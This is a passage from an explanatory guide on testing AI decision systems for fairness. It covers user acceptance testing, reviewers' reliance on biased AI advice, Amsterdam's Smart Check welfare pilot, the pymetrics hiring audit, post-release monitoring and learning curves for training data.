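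The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) makes testing a firmer requirement but is vaguer about who takes part. It says agencies "must" carry out user acceptance testing and scenario testing with diverse end users, in the settings where those users will use the system. An agency could read "end users" to mean only its own caseworkers and leave claimants out of the testing.

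For the council's heating grant, the sessions might look like this.

| Participants | Task | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants, including disabled people and people who speak little English | Apply using their own phone, assistive software or a paper form, then read the decision letter | Whether they finish, where they need help, and whether they can explain the decision and how to appeal |
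| Caseworkers | Decide a set of claims using the system's recommendations | Each decision, the time it took, which documents they opened, and every override |
| Support staff | Help a caller who is stuck halfway through the form | Whether they can see what the caller sees and solve the problem |
| Advocates from advice centres, refuges and disability groups | Enter former clients' situations, with identifying details changed | Situations that the form has no place for or the system gets wrong |

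The support task reflects the Commonwealth Ombudsman's advice that staff who help users should be able to see the same system the user sees. Advocates are especially useful testers because they have dealt with many people whose claims went wrong, while most applicants know only their own case.

The people who would struggle most with the system are often the least likely to volunteer. The council can reach more of them by recruiting through support organisations, paying participants and holding some sessions at an advice centre. It should also give applicants invented circumstances to enter and promise that nothing they do will affect a real claim.

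Overall results can hide a serious failure for one group. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025), a testing framework for the British public sector, gives examples of results to report, such as 90% of users completing the task and an average satisfaction rating of 4.2 out of 5. But if 10 of 100 participants use a screen reader, which reads a page aloud for blind people, and none of them can submit the form, the completion rate could still be 90%. To detect such failures, the council needs to ask participants, with their consent, which groups they belong to.

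### A fairness requirement written as a test

"The system must be fair to disabled people" cannot serve as an acceptance criterion, because two observers could watch the same session and disagree about whether it passed. ISTQB describes a format called Given–When–Then, which states the starting conditions, the action and the required result. One requirement for the heating grant could read:

- Given an invented household that qualifies for the grant, and 20 people who use a screen reader and 20 who do not, none of whom has seen the form before,
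- When each person applies for that household on their own device, without help from the project team,
- Then at least 18 people in each group submit a complete application within 45 minutes, and the system approves every complete application.

The approval condition matters because a screen-reader user might reach the end of the form without noticing that the software had put a figure in the wrong box.

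If 18 of 20 people in a group succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. A test this small can catch a form that most screen-reader users cannot complete, but it could easily miss a moderate disadvantage.

*RAI Acceptance Testing*, advice on "responsible AI" from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, treats acceptance tests as a contract between the customer and the developers. The customer can write them before the developers start work. CSIRO recommends keeping a record of who dealt with each problem and how, and suggests appointing a test leader for each ethical principle. If monitoring detects bias after release, the reports go back to the leader for bias testing. CSIRO acknowledges that such tests may not cover every ethical concern and may need frequent updates.

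A council that buys its system could write the test into the purchase contract and make part of the payment depend on the system passing.

### What users find that developers miss

Developers often base categories on the circumstances they know. The heating-grant form might require a current address, which a woman in a refuge may have to keep secret. It might ask for a monthly income, although a seasonal worker earns nothing for half the year. Comparing error rates would not reveal either problem if the people affected gave up before submitting the form.

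Even fairness specialists overlook some biases. *Product Fairness Testing for Developers*, a 2024 Google tutorial by Rashid, Chaganty and colleagues, teaches developers to search machine-generated conversations for questions that stereotype people. It lists age, class, gender, race and ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation as examples of characteristics to consider, but not disability. Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that their list is centred on the United States and that they may have missed unfair biases elsewhere. They also found that the software they used to rate words classed "submissive" and "fickle" as positive.

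Accessibility problems often come from assumptions about what everyone can do. Boban warns that an AI system may be built for people who read and write fluently, which excludes some people with dyslexia or learning disabilities. A form that logs people out after 15 minutes may work for most applicants but not for someone who types with one finger.

An accurate explanation can still be useless to the person who reads it. Suppose the council's letter says "residence criterion not met". An applicant who spent five months in a refuge may not realise that this time counts as residence, so she doesn't appeal. The Digital Transformation Agency requires agencies to test whether the target audience can understand a system's outputs. A good way to test a letter is to ask readers to explain in their own words why the council refused the claim and what they would do next. Asking them whether the letter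 is clear is a weak test, because many people will politely say yes.

Users sometimes find bias without being asked to look for it, which researchers call user-led or everyday auditing. In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic photo cropping seemed to favour white faces. They tested this by posting tall images with a white face at one end and a Black face at the other. Twitter said it had checked the tool for racial and gender bias before release and found none. Its later analysis found a modest preference for white faces, and the company began showing most photos on phones uncropped.

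Twitter's users could run as many tests as they liked and compare the results in public. A grant applicant usually sees only the decision on their own application and has nothing to compare it with. An acceptance test can recreate some of the Twitter users' advantages by letting participants change details in an application, resubmit it and discuss the results together.

Software can also help testers notice whom they have left out. *Bita* (Johnson, Magalhaes and de Souza Santos, 2025) describes an assistant that reviews test plans using a language model and a collection of fairness research. The researchers built it because many existing fairness tools are poorly documented, fail to run properly or require expertise in machine learning. Given a test plan for a sign-language translator, the assistant pointed out that it had no cases with older signers or different signing speeds. For a "smart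 lipstick" application, it recommended testing with people who have limited motor control.

Johnson and colleagues tested Bita on simulated scenarios based on these two products, so its value to working testers is still uncertain. A tool like this could help the council decide whom to invite, but it can't replace inviting them, because an older signer may run into problems the research literature doesn't cover.

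### What users cannot see

A participant sees too few cases to notice most differences between groups. Suppose a caseworker handles ten claims from men and ten from women, and the system approves 50% of men's claims and 45% of women's. The expected difference is half an approval. Pooling the results of 30 caseworkers would give 300 claims from each group, far fewer than the roughly 1,560 per group needed to detect this gap reliably.

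If staff notice no bias, that is almost no evidence that a system treats groups equally. If a caseworker does suspect bias, perhaps after seeing three women refused in a row, the team can follow up with paired tests or more scenarios.

Staff also cannot judge cases that never reach them. A recruiter who sees only the ten applicants on a shortlist may find them all excellent and not know that the system rejected someone better. The session should include a sample of rejected applications, mixed in with the shortlisted ones and without the system's scores.

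### Reviewers who follow biased advice

Many organisations rely on a human reviewer to catch a system's mistakes. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review. It also announces an experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, published as *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), that tested how well this safeguard works.

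The researchers recruited 528 people in the United States through an online platform and had them screen CVs for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and then chose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white men, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with equally good CVs. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and they discarded any round in which a participant chose him. In every remaining round, the participant therefore chose both candidates from one racial group and only one from the other.

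Participants did the first round without advice. In the other three they saw recommendations that they believed came from an AI system, though the researchers had set them in advance. One set was neutral, one was moderately biased, and one was severely biased, recommending candidates from only one group. The researchers copied the moderate bias towards white candidates from the rates at which three real language models had favoured them, and reversed those rates for the opposite bias. The table shows how often the advice favoured white candidates and the estimated chance that a participant did.

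| Advice | High-paid jobs: advice | High-paid jobs: participants | Low-paid jobs: advice | Low-paid jobs: participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Only white candidates recommended | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
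| Only non-white candidates recommended | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

When the advice was moderately biased, participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from the recommendations. They resisted severely biased advice a little, but still followed it about 85% to 90% of the time. They had shown no significant racial preference when they worked alone, so the bias in their choices came almost entirely from the advice.

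Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor changed their choices, so asking them what they thought of the advice would not have revealed how much it influenced them. For high-paid jobs, they were 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates when the advice recommended only non-white candidates than when they had no advice.

The university also reported that bias fell by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, a timed sorting exercise meant to measure unconscious associations. Wilson and colleagues found that taking the test first changed the overall pattern of choices, but no individual before-and-after comparison was statistically significant, so the evidence for the 13% drop is weaker than it sounds.

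Experienced recruiters would probably follow biased advice less closely than the participants in this experiment did. Most participants had little or no hiring experience, nothing depended on their choices, and the four main candidates were equally good, so the recommendation was one of the few differences between them. Wilson and colleagues also had to discard 429 rounds because of an error in how often the simulated system recommended each group.

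Professionals in a European experiment followed the advice much less closely. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan, and was paid according to how well one of the chosen applicants had done on a real task. Some worked alone, while others had either a "fair" AI system that ignored sex and nationality or a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had and warned that relying on the generic system could lead them to discriminate.

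Participants were as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one, and neither influenced them much. Even when the system graded one applicant much higher than the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. This small influence was still enough to change who benefited. Participants working alone slightly favoured women, but this preference disappeared with the fair system and became a preference for men with the generic one. The fair system did not reduce bias by nationality.

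Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants distrusted algorithms rather than following them blindly, and sometimes overrode the fair system to suit their own preferences. The two experiments differed in how much people relied on advice, perhaps because the European participants could see real differences in education and interview scores. In both, biased advice led to biased decisions. An organisation can't assume that its reviewers will behave like either group, so it needs to measure how they behave.

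The council could test human review by giving caseworkers a mixture of claims with correct recommendations, wrong recommendations and none, with the same kinds of error planted in claims from different groups. If caseworkers correct 16 of 20 wrong refusals for non-disabled applicants but only 9 of 20 for disabled applicants, human review is adding to the unfairness. Announcing the planted errors in advance would make staff unusually alert, so the council should explain them afterwards and promise that the results will not affect anyone's appraisal.

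The session can also show whether reviewers can disagree with the system in practice. The NSW Ombudsman's *What to consider when introducing or reviewing automated decision-making (ADM) systems*, advice for public agencies in New South Wales, lists what a human decision-maker may need, including enough time, access to the information the system used, an understanding of how it works, and the authority and practical ability to override it. If accepting a recommendation takes one click and rejecting it takes a manager's signature, most caseworkers will learn to accept. The NSW Ombudsman also warns that a system's outputs can gradually gain more control over decisions, which a one-day session cannot reveal.

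### Who can refuse release

O'Reilly's *Software Testing Practice* defines acceptance criteria as the exit criteria that a system must satisfy before a user, a customer or another "authorized entity" accepts it. The council's criteria might be:

- Both groups pass the screen-reader test.
- Caseworkers correct at least 18 of 20 planted wrong refusals for disabled applicants, and at least 18 of 20 for other applicants.
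- At least nine in ten readers of a refusal letter, in each group tested, can explain the reason and how to appeal.
- No participant has found an error affecting a protected group that the developers have not yet fixed.

Somebody also needs the power to enforce the acceptance criteria. In Boban's framework, the test report recommends releasing the system, releasing it with conditions or sending it back for more work. Senior managers and governance boards then decide. If a disparity between groups remains, someone must sign it off and give a reason.

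The managers who decide whether to release the system may also be responsible for meeting the launch date. The NSW Ombudsman recommends that lawyers who helped design a system should not be the ones who check how it interprets the law, and the same reasoning applies to the release decision. The council could let the head of its appeals team block release if the system fails any acceptance criterion, and require the chief executive to publish reasons for overruling a block.

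Participants rarely have this power. Amsterdam's advisory council of benefit recipients, for instance, opposed the city's welfare model, but the city piloted it anyway. Caseworkers may also hesitate to fail a system that their own manager wants to launch. The council running the test can at least collect each participant's verdict separately and anonymously, and answer every objection in writing before it decides. If a criterion fails, caseworkers should keep deciding claims without the system until the developers have fixed the problem and new participants have repeated the test.

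## Pilots and audits on real cases

Written test cases cover only the situations that testers thought of. Real cases include blurred payslips, contradictory dates and half-finished forms, which testers rarely invent. They also show how often each situation comes up, and therefore how many people in each group get a wrong decision. Finally, they can reveal distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the cases it later decides. For example, a model trained on applications made during a pandemic may be used on quite different applicants two years later.

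When a system is tested on real cases, nobody knows the right answers in advance, and a mistake can cost someone their rent money. It therefore makes sense to start with a trial in which the system's output has no consequences, and to let the system influence real decisions only if it passes.

### Running a trial, a pilot or an audit

In a silent or shadow trial, the system processes real applications while staff decide them in the usual way. The council with the heating grant could run its system on three months of new applications without showing caseworkers the results. Reviewers who haven't seen the system's answer or the caseworker's would then work out the correct decision for every application on which the two disagreed, and for a random sample of the rest, because both can make the same mistake. The council would also learn how often its caseworkers wrongly refuse people in each group,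 and could compare the system with them.

A silent trial cannot show what staff will do with the system's recommendations, so the council needs a live pilot, in which the output affects real people. It should choose at random which applications go through the system and which go to caseworkers alone. If a local factory closes halfway through, the change in applicants will affect both sets equally, and the council won't mistake it for an effect of the system. Before the pilot starts, the council should also decide which results would end it and how applicants can get a person to review their case.

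Pilots are often too small to test fairness. If a system wrongly refuses 4% of qualified applicants in one group and 6% in another, a pilot needs about 1,860 qualified applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Once a system has been in use for a while, auditors can examine its past decisions. They need a record of every case, including people who withdrew and people the system rejected at the first stage. Each record must include the date, the version of the system, its score and the final decision. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an independent audit of a public employment agency, used five years of past decisions to compare groups at different stages of recruitment and over time. It notes that there have been few independent evaluations of systems that public bodies actually use.

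Privacy law may prevent outsiders from seeing individual records. Auditors can instead design the tests for the organisation to run, and receive only totals for each group. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative news organisation, used this method to examine Smart Check, a welfare model in Amsterdam. The auditors have to trust the organisation's figures, and the organisation has to be able to reproduce them. Amsterdam could not recreate its original division of the data into training and test cases, and some of its results differed slightly from its published ones. Keeping an exact copy of the model and the test data would have avoided this.

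### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing a model to replace the caseworker's first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a higher share of investigations, and avoid bias. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) traces the city's caution to a national scandal over the Dutch government's use of an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Nearly 35,000 parents were falsely accused, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

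Smart Check used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out sex and nationality, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It chose a type of model that lets people see how each input affects the score. It sent applications for investigation if they scored above 0.56.

The labels came from 3,400 past investigations and recorded whether each case had been worth investigating. Caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate, so the data contained little information about everyone else. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The city also admitted that staff could interpret the label subjectively.

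The city's main measure of fairness was the number of people wrongly flagged as a share of everyone in the group, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. The table shows how much the choice of measure mattered for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
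| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people with nothing to investigate (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants fared worse on the last. These figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch ones warranted investigation. Those shares are so high that the figures probably come from past investigations rather than ordinary applications.

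### The citizen council and the first test

City staff presented the project in late 2021 to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. After further meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a risk factor for fraud, and thought the city was using too much personal data to find a small number of irregularities. It put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%. It also objected to the lack of transparency and democratic control.

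The city dropped age and some other inputs but continued the project, which its data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte had all approved. The council's advice therefore changed the model but did not determine whether the city should use one, the question council members cared about most.

The city first tested the model on real applications in a trial without consequences, using applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications the model flagged. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

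The city also measured the caseworkers' mistakes, which few organisations do before introducing a system. Caseworkers had the opposite tendency to the model and more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals. On this evidence, replacing them with the model would have shifted needless investigations from one group to another.

To correct the bias by nationality, the developers reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more and others for less. In the retest, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. Internal tests suggested that it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Reweighting did not remove the gap between men and women, and it widened the gap between full-time parents and people without children, a gap the city had not measured. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could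 treat migrants fairly overall and still discriminate against migrant women.

### The 2023 pilot

The city then used the model to screen nearly 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June to August 2023, while the city dates its start to April. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Both gaps were the reverse of those in the first test. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model also led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

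The city's account is more favourable. Openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts may rest on different comparisons. Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city had nothing to compare it with. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the official Algorithm Register fits Lighthouse Reports' finding better, because it describes enforcement staff checking the applications the model flagged, while other staff handled the rest and could still refer one for investigation.

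In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the Smart Check project because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. Members of the project team had wanted about 12 more months of testing. The city council agreed to the decision on 17 April 2024. The city estimated that Smart Check had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Caseworkers went back to doing the screening. The city had already measured their bias against women and Dutch nationals, and it has not corrected that bias.

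### Why the bias may have reversed

Chance could explain at least part of the reversal. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 12.2% of them and 10% of the men, the women's rate would be 22% higher. Even if the model treated both sexes alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in six. Reliably detecting a real difference of that size would take about 3,200 women and 3,200 men. If the rates were twice as high, at 24.4% and 20%, chance would produce a relative gap that large only about 3% of the time. The extra year the team wanted might have provided enough applications to settle the question.

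The applicants may also have changed. The first test covered applications from 2021 and early 2022, when the pandemic was still affecting who lost work, and the pilot took place more than a year later. If more Dutch applicants in 2023 had several past addresses, for example, but had done nothing wrong, the same model would have wrongly flagged more of them.

Changes in the way staff checked the flags could have had a similar effect. Experts in the first test knew that their reinvestigations would not affect the applicants, while enforcement staff in the pilot were handling live cases. Because "investigation-worthy" is such a subjective label, enforcement staff could have dismissed flags on women and Dutch applicants more readily than other flags, which would make the model look biased against those groups even if its scores were sound.

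The reweighting may also have contributed to the change in the nationality gap. It made the model more likely to flag Western applicants, and a correction that suits one set of applications can be too strong for the next. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on simulated data with accurate labels. Reweighting narrowed the gap between groups in the share of true cases missed, but partly by making the model worse for one group. When a minority had the higher base rate, the model missed 6 percentage points more of that group's true cases, and this increase accounted for about three-quarters of the apparent improvement. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the usual performance figures would not have revealed the problem. The simulations show that reweighting can move errors from one group to another, but not that it did so in Amsterdam. Reweighting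 also does not easily explain the reversal between men and women, because the developers adjusted only for nationality.

The cut-off of 0.56 was probably too low, because the developers had trained the model on data in which more than half of the cases warranted investigation. That would explain the extra investigations but not, by itself, the change in who was wrongly flagged.

Lighthouse Reports could not determine the cause. The city could have learned more by also running the original model silently on the pilot applications and having staff check the flags from both versions without knowing which had raised them. If the original model's nationality gap had reversed too, the reweighting could not have been the main cause.

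### Does fixing one measure always worsen another?

Reweighting narrowed the nationality gap in false positives but widened the gap in the false discovery rate. Lighthouse Reports considers this mathematically inevitable when base rates differ, and writes that reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another definition". This claim depends on Chouldechova's theorem, which shows only that a system that makes false flags cannot equalise precision, false positive rates and true positive rates when base rates differ. The theorem does not show that reducing one gap always widens another.

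The earlier benefits office example is a counterexample. Raising the model's precision to 90% in both groups narrows the gap in false positive rates and reduces the gap in the share of people flagged from 20 percentage points to 17.8. The false discovery rates stay equal, so none of the three gaps widens.

The theorem applies even less directly to Amsterdam's chosen measure, because

share of the group wrongly flagged = share of the group flagged × false discovery rate

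The share of people wrongly flagged equals the share flagged multiplied by the false discovery rate, so all three measures can be equal across two groups even if their base rates differ. Suppose a system flags 100 of 1,000 people in each group, and 40 of those flags are wrong. Both groups then have 10% flagged, a false discovery rate of 40% and 4% wrongly flagged. But if 80 people in group A and 160 in group B really had errors in their applications, the 60 correct flags in each group cover 75% of the people with errors in group A and only 37.5% in group B, even though the system passes all three tests.

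Trade-offs are still common in practice, because developers often close a gap between groups without giving the model better information. In Amsterdam's original figures, flags on non-Dutch applicants were right more often than flags on Dutch applicants. Flagging fewer non-Dutch people would tend to leave only the strongest cases, while flagging more Dutch people would tend to add weaker ones. Both changes would widen the gap in the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong. A vendor in this position can fairly say that its repair involved a trade-off, but not that a better model is mathematically impossible.

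### The pymetrics study

Amsterdam had too few cases to be sure of its findings. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 4,197,168 job applications, and its results depended on how the researchers grouped the applications. The data came from pymetrics, which screens job applicants through online games, and covered about 3.4 million people who applied for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics could not edit or veto the research.

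Applicants played 12 or 16 games designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and trust. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in the pymetrics database. The model recommended applicants who scored at least 0.5. Employers would probably reject the others without a person looking at their applications. The games included no questions about race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model before using it.

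When the researchers pooled all the applications, the results passed the four-fifths rule. The models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio was 0.90, above the rule's threshold of 0.8. An earlier study by pymetrics staff reached a similar conclusion.

Bommasani and colleagues then analysed each position separately. They left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had stated their race, and counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. Because they were testing hundreds of positions, they also applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which is meant to keep false alarms to about 5% of the flagged positions.

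| Group | Positions analysed | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Asian | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

Of all applications from Black applicants, 25.87% went to positions with adverse impact against Black applicants. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants was 14.74%. (Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, gives the first figure as 26% of Black applicants, but the paper's figure for applicants, rather than applications, is 30.7%.) If both groups had been recommended for those positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

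### How pooling hides a gap, or creates one

Gaps in opposite directions can cancel out completely. Suppose a vendor screens applicants for a warehouse job and a finance job, and 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each.

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.63 |
| Finance job | 40 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 0.57 |
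| Both jobs together | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.00 |

The pooled result looks perfectly fair, although both jobs fail the four-fifths rule. The vendor's favorable treatment of Black warehouse applicants does not help a Black applicant who wants the finance job.

Pooling can also make a fair system look unfair. Suppose one job accepts 80% of applicants and another accepts 20%, and each job's rate is the same for every group. If most Black applicants choose the second job and most other applicants choose the first, the combined figures will show a large gap. Separate analysis avoids both errors, but it leaves some jobs with too few applicants to test. Auditors can combine these jobs by averaging the gaps within each one. This can detect a small bias that runs in the same direction everywhere, and differences in which jobs people apply for will not distort it. Opposite gaps would still cancel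 out, so the separate results belong in the report too.

In the pymetrics data, grouping positions into broad categories was not much better than pooling them all at revealing adverse impact. When Bommasani and colleagues combined positions by type of occupation, only architecture and engineering had ratios below 0.8, for Black and Asian applicants. The combined ratio for Black applicants in computing and mathematics narrowly passed at 0.81, although one in six of the positions analysed had adverse impact against them after correction. The official guidance for New York City's bias-audit law appears to tell auditors to merge data from a vendor's different employers, and an audit done that way could easily miss the adverse impact this study found.

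Auditing one position at a time misses whether the same person is being rejected everywhere. A vendor can detect this from its records, but a single employer can't. Among people who applied for four pymetrics positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. If each rejection had been independent, at the average rate of about 42%, the figure would have been roughly 3%. The company reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against someone at several employers. Bommasani and colleagues found no such pattern in the data from Kline and colleagues' experiment with fictitious applicants, where rejections were consistent with employers deciding independently.

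The study's data ends in 2022 and comes from one vendor that tests applicants with games, so it is weak evidence of how today's language models screen CVs. Race is missing for about 60% of applicants. The researchers think they underestimated the number of people affected, partly because they had to leave out positions with too few known cases. But if people who state their race differ from those who don't, the true gaps could be larger or smaller. The researchers also did not know how well applicants would have done the jobs or whom employers hired. The adverse impact they found can justify an investigation but does not by itself make a test unlawful.

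### Monitoring after release

A system that passed its pilot can become unfair later, when the applicants, the rules or the software change. In October 2024 the Dutch data protection authority advised public bodies that profile people to examine the risk of discrimination before they start and to check for it periodically afterwards. In the legal article *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering*, Çapkurt (2025) lists these checks among five conditions under which the authority thinks public bodies need no specific legislation to profile people. Çapkurt disputes that conclusion.

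The pymetrics results strongly support monitoring each kind of decision separately. An employer should have separate figures for each job and each stage of recruitment, and a benefits agency for each type of benefit and each office. Separate figures for each version of the software help show whether an update caused a change. Each set of figures should cover the groups and combinations of groups named in the test plan. Amsterdam's experience with parents suggests occasionally checking groups outside the plan too, and treating any gap as a reason to collect new evidence.

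A comparison group makes the figures much easier to interpret. An agency could keep sending a random 10% of cases to staff who work without the system. If wrongful flags on women rise only among cases the system screens, the system is the likely cause. A rise in both groups probably means that the applicants, or the way staff check them, have changed. The comparison also shows whether switching the system off would help anyone, which Amsterdam's officials could not tell from the pilot.

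Checking a random sample of unflagged cases is the only direct way to find out whom a system misses. In the earlier example, the system flagged 100 people in each group and was right about 60 of them, so the flagged cases alone show no difference between the groups. If staff also checked 300 of the 900 unflagged people in each group, they would expect to find about 7 errors in group A and 33 in group B, or about 20 and 100 missed errors among all the unflagged people. If a flag led to extra medical care instead of an investigation, the roughly 100 people missed in group B would be patients who needed help and didn't get it.

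Random checks also weaken the feedback loop, because a retrained model can then learn about errors among people the old model did not flag. The checks burden people whom nobody suspects, so they should begin with documents the agency already holds, and a home visit should require stronger grounds than random selection. Checkers should not know which cases the system flagged, because knowing could influence what they find.

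Frequent monitoring produces false alarms. An agency that tests one gap between groups every month at the 5% significance level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the system is perfectly fair. The plan could require a second month of new data before the agency changes the system, unless the first result points to serious harm. In that case, the agency can send the affected group's cases back to staff while it investigates, provided it knows how those staff treat the same group.

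## When more training data reduces unfairness

When a test shows that a system makes more mistakes about one group than another, many developers collect more training data. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 267 people who worked on machine learning products. Of the 21% whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem, 73% (about 41 people) said they had collected more data, making it the most common remedy. The exact percentage is unreliable because the group was small and the researchers recruited partly by asking contacts to pass the survey on. But many of the 35 practitioners they interviewed also said their teams looked first to the training data, not the model.

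Some developers had good reason to collect more training data because they could identify which examples were missing. One team's captioning software often labelled women doctors as nurses, and the team traced the mistake to imbalances in its training images. An engineer working on automated essay marking needed more high-scoring essays by African American students because the existing data contained very few.

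Chen, Johansson and Sontag make a general case for collecting more data in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018). Most fairness methods take the training data as fixed and close a gap between groups by restricting or correcting the model, which can make its predictions less accurate. Some equalise error rates by changing some predictions at random, which would be hard to justify in a hospital that is assessing how ill its patients are. More data can improve predictions for the group the model serves badly without worsening them for anyone else, though the organisation has to pay to collect it.

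### Variance, bias and noise

To work out when more training data will reduce unfairness, Chen, Johansson and Sontag divide each group's error into three parts. The names of these parts come from statistics, where "bias" does not mean prejudice.

| Part of the error | Where it comes from | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | The model depends too much on which people happened to be in the training data | More examples |
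| Bias | The type of model cannot fit the group's pattern | A more flexible model |
| Noise | People with identical inputs have different outcomes | Better or additional inputs |

Suppose a bank's records include only 40 self-employed women, three of whom fell ill and missed payments. The model may learn that self-employed women are poor risks, although a different 40 would have led it to another conclusion. This error comes from variance, and a few thousand more records of self-employed women would largely remove it.

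Bias arises, for example, if the model can only raise or lower its score steadily with age. This may suit a group whose risk falls throughout life but not one whose risk rises again after 60. More records would help the bank find the best straight line, but no straight line can match the second group's curved pattern.

Noise remains even with a perfect model. Two seasonal workers may submit identical applications even though one has six months' savings and the other has none. If the form has no question about savings, no model can distinguish between them, however many seasonal workers are in the data.

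The gap between two groups is the sum of the differences in these parts:

gap = difference in noise + difference in bias + difference in variance

If the noise differs between groups, developers can close the gap completely only by adding information or by making the predictions for at least one group worse than they need to be.

All of this assumes that the recorded labels are correct, and Chen, Johansson and Sontag explicitly set label bias aside. For the health-care program that predicted cost, the calculation would explain errors in the cost predictions but provide no information about illness.

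### Reading a learning curve

A learning curve shows how a model's error falls as the training data grows. Suppose the error for group B follows

error = 0.16 + 2.53 ÷ √n

where n is the number of training records from the group. The second term is the variance, which shrinks as n grows. The 0.16 is the floor, made up of bias and noise. Suppose group A's curve has the same shape but a floor of 0.10, and the bank already has 64,000 records from that group, giving an error of 11%.

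| Records from group B | Group B's error | Gap with group A |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24% | 13 points |
| 4,000 | 20% | 9 points |
| 16,000 | 18% | 7 points |
| 64,000 | 17% | 6 points |

The first 3,000 extra records narrow the gap by four points, the next 12,000 by two and the next 48,000 by only one. The dataset is then balanced, with 64,000 records for each group, but the gap is still six points. Unlimited data would reduce the error rates to 16% and 10%, leaving the same gap. Collecting more records was worthwhile because the shortage caused more than half of the original gap, but the rest needs a different remedy.

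A team can estimate such a curve before paying for new data. It sets aside test records from each group, trains the model on random subsets of the remaining data (for example, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 records), and measures each group's error at each size. Small subsets give erratic results, so the team should repeat the training at each size with different records. Chen, Johansson and Sontag averaged 50 repetitions, then fitted a curve of the form error = a ÷ nᵇ + floor, in which b controls how quickly the error falls. In the bank's example, b is one half.

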